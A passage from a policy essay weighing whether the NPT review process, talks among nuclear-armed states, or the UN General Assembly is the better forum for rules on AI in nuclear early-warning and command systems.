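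Their best argument is that the NPT, which has 191 parties, binds the five nuclear-weapon states to a common process where they regularly face governments that would suffer from a nuclear war but have no say in starting one. A country such as Thailand has no seat in talks between Washington and Beijing, but at an NPT meeting it can ask both how they check a machine's warning. A refusal to answer would also be informative. Any sentence the parties agreed on would also serve as a standard at later conferences. Sethi and Samudra give another reason to keep working through the treaty, though they do not argue specifically for addressing AI there. They say nobody could build a treaty with the same scope and membership today, and they want middle powers without nuclear weapons to take more responsibility for the NPT.

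What happened in May is strong evidence against this view. One firm objection was apparently enough to remove a sentence that asked less of the nuclear-weapon states than three of them had already promised. Detailed rules on warning software would give 191 governments far more to object to, and a dispute over Iran could still prevent agreement. Any agreement would also leave out four nuclear-armed states. India's absence is becoming more important, since SIPRI estimates that it had 12 warheads deployed on missiles by January 2026, apparently up from none a year earlier.

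Kimball's proposals point to talks among the nuclear-armed states themselves. He does not reject the NPT, and his association's magazine faulted the conference for doing too little. But only the governments that own the command systems can change them, and only their officers and engineers know in detail how they work. A small group could discuss false alarms or firebreaks in confidence, which would be impossible in a UN plenary. India and Pakistan could take part without first resolving their status under the NPT. The 2024 understanding is some evidence for this approach, because two presidents agreed on a sentence that the NPT conference could not adopt.

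These talks can take place only if governments are willing to hold them. In April the Chinese disarmament official Sun Xiaobo said that China had "no interest" in the strategic stability talks proposed by the United States. After the conference the Russian deputy foreign minister, Sergei Ryabkov, said that the conditions for a strategic dialogue were "currently fundamentally lacking". Both were rejecting a broad American agenda, and a narrower discussion of AI might be easier to accept. The Shenzhen talks suggest that this is true for China, but there is no similar sign from Russia. States without nuclear weapons would also have to trust whatever the participants chose to tell them.

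Mexico has put most of its effort into the General Assembly, though it has also raised the subject elsewhere. All nine nuclear-armed states are members of the Assembly, and a majority can adopt detailed language over their objections, but it cannot make them explain their systems. Sponsors can also bring the subject back every year, revise the wording and see which governments have changed position. Mennesson and Harjani argue that resolution 80/23 created a key platform for continuing dialogue on the human role in nuclear command. ORF is more doubtful because the governments concerned are so divided.

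Nakamitsu comes closest to saying that the NPT is the wrong place for this discussion, in a remark IPS attributed to her before the conference that it "may not be the forum". Citizen Portal, a site that summarises public meetings, paraphrases her as saying that the NPT review might not address military AI directly, although discussions were under way in Geneva and elsewhere. In both versions she may only have been predicting what delegates would do, rather than arguing that they should leave the subject alone. Three days later, Guterres asked them to take it up.

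Much of the disagreement is about what a forum should produce. Firebreaks and procedures for checking warnings are a matter for the nuclear-armed states, because they depend on secrets those states will not share at a large conference. The NPT is better suited to making five of those states report on what they have done, provided they accept questions. States could hold both kinds of talks, and progress in the smaller group would give the NPT parties something definite to ask about when they meet in Vienna in July 2028. It looks unrealistic to expect NPT members to write the technical rules, since in May they could not keep even the general principle in a draft.
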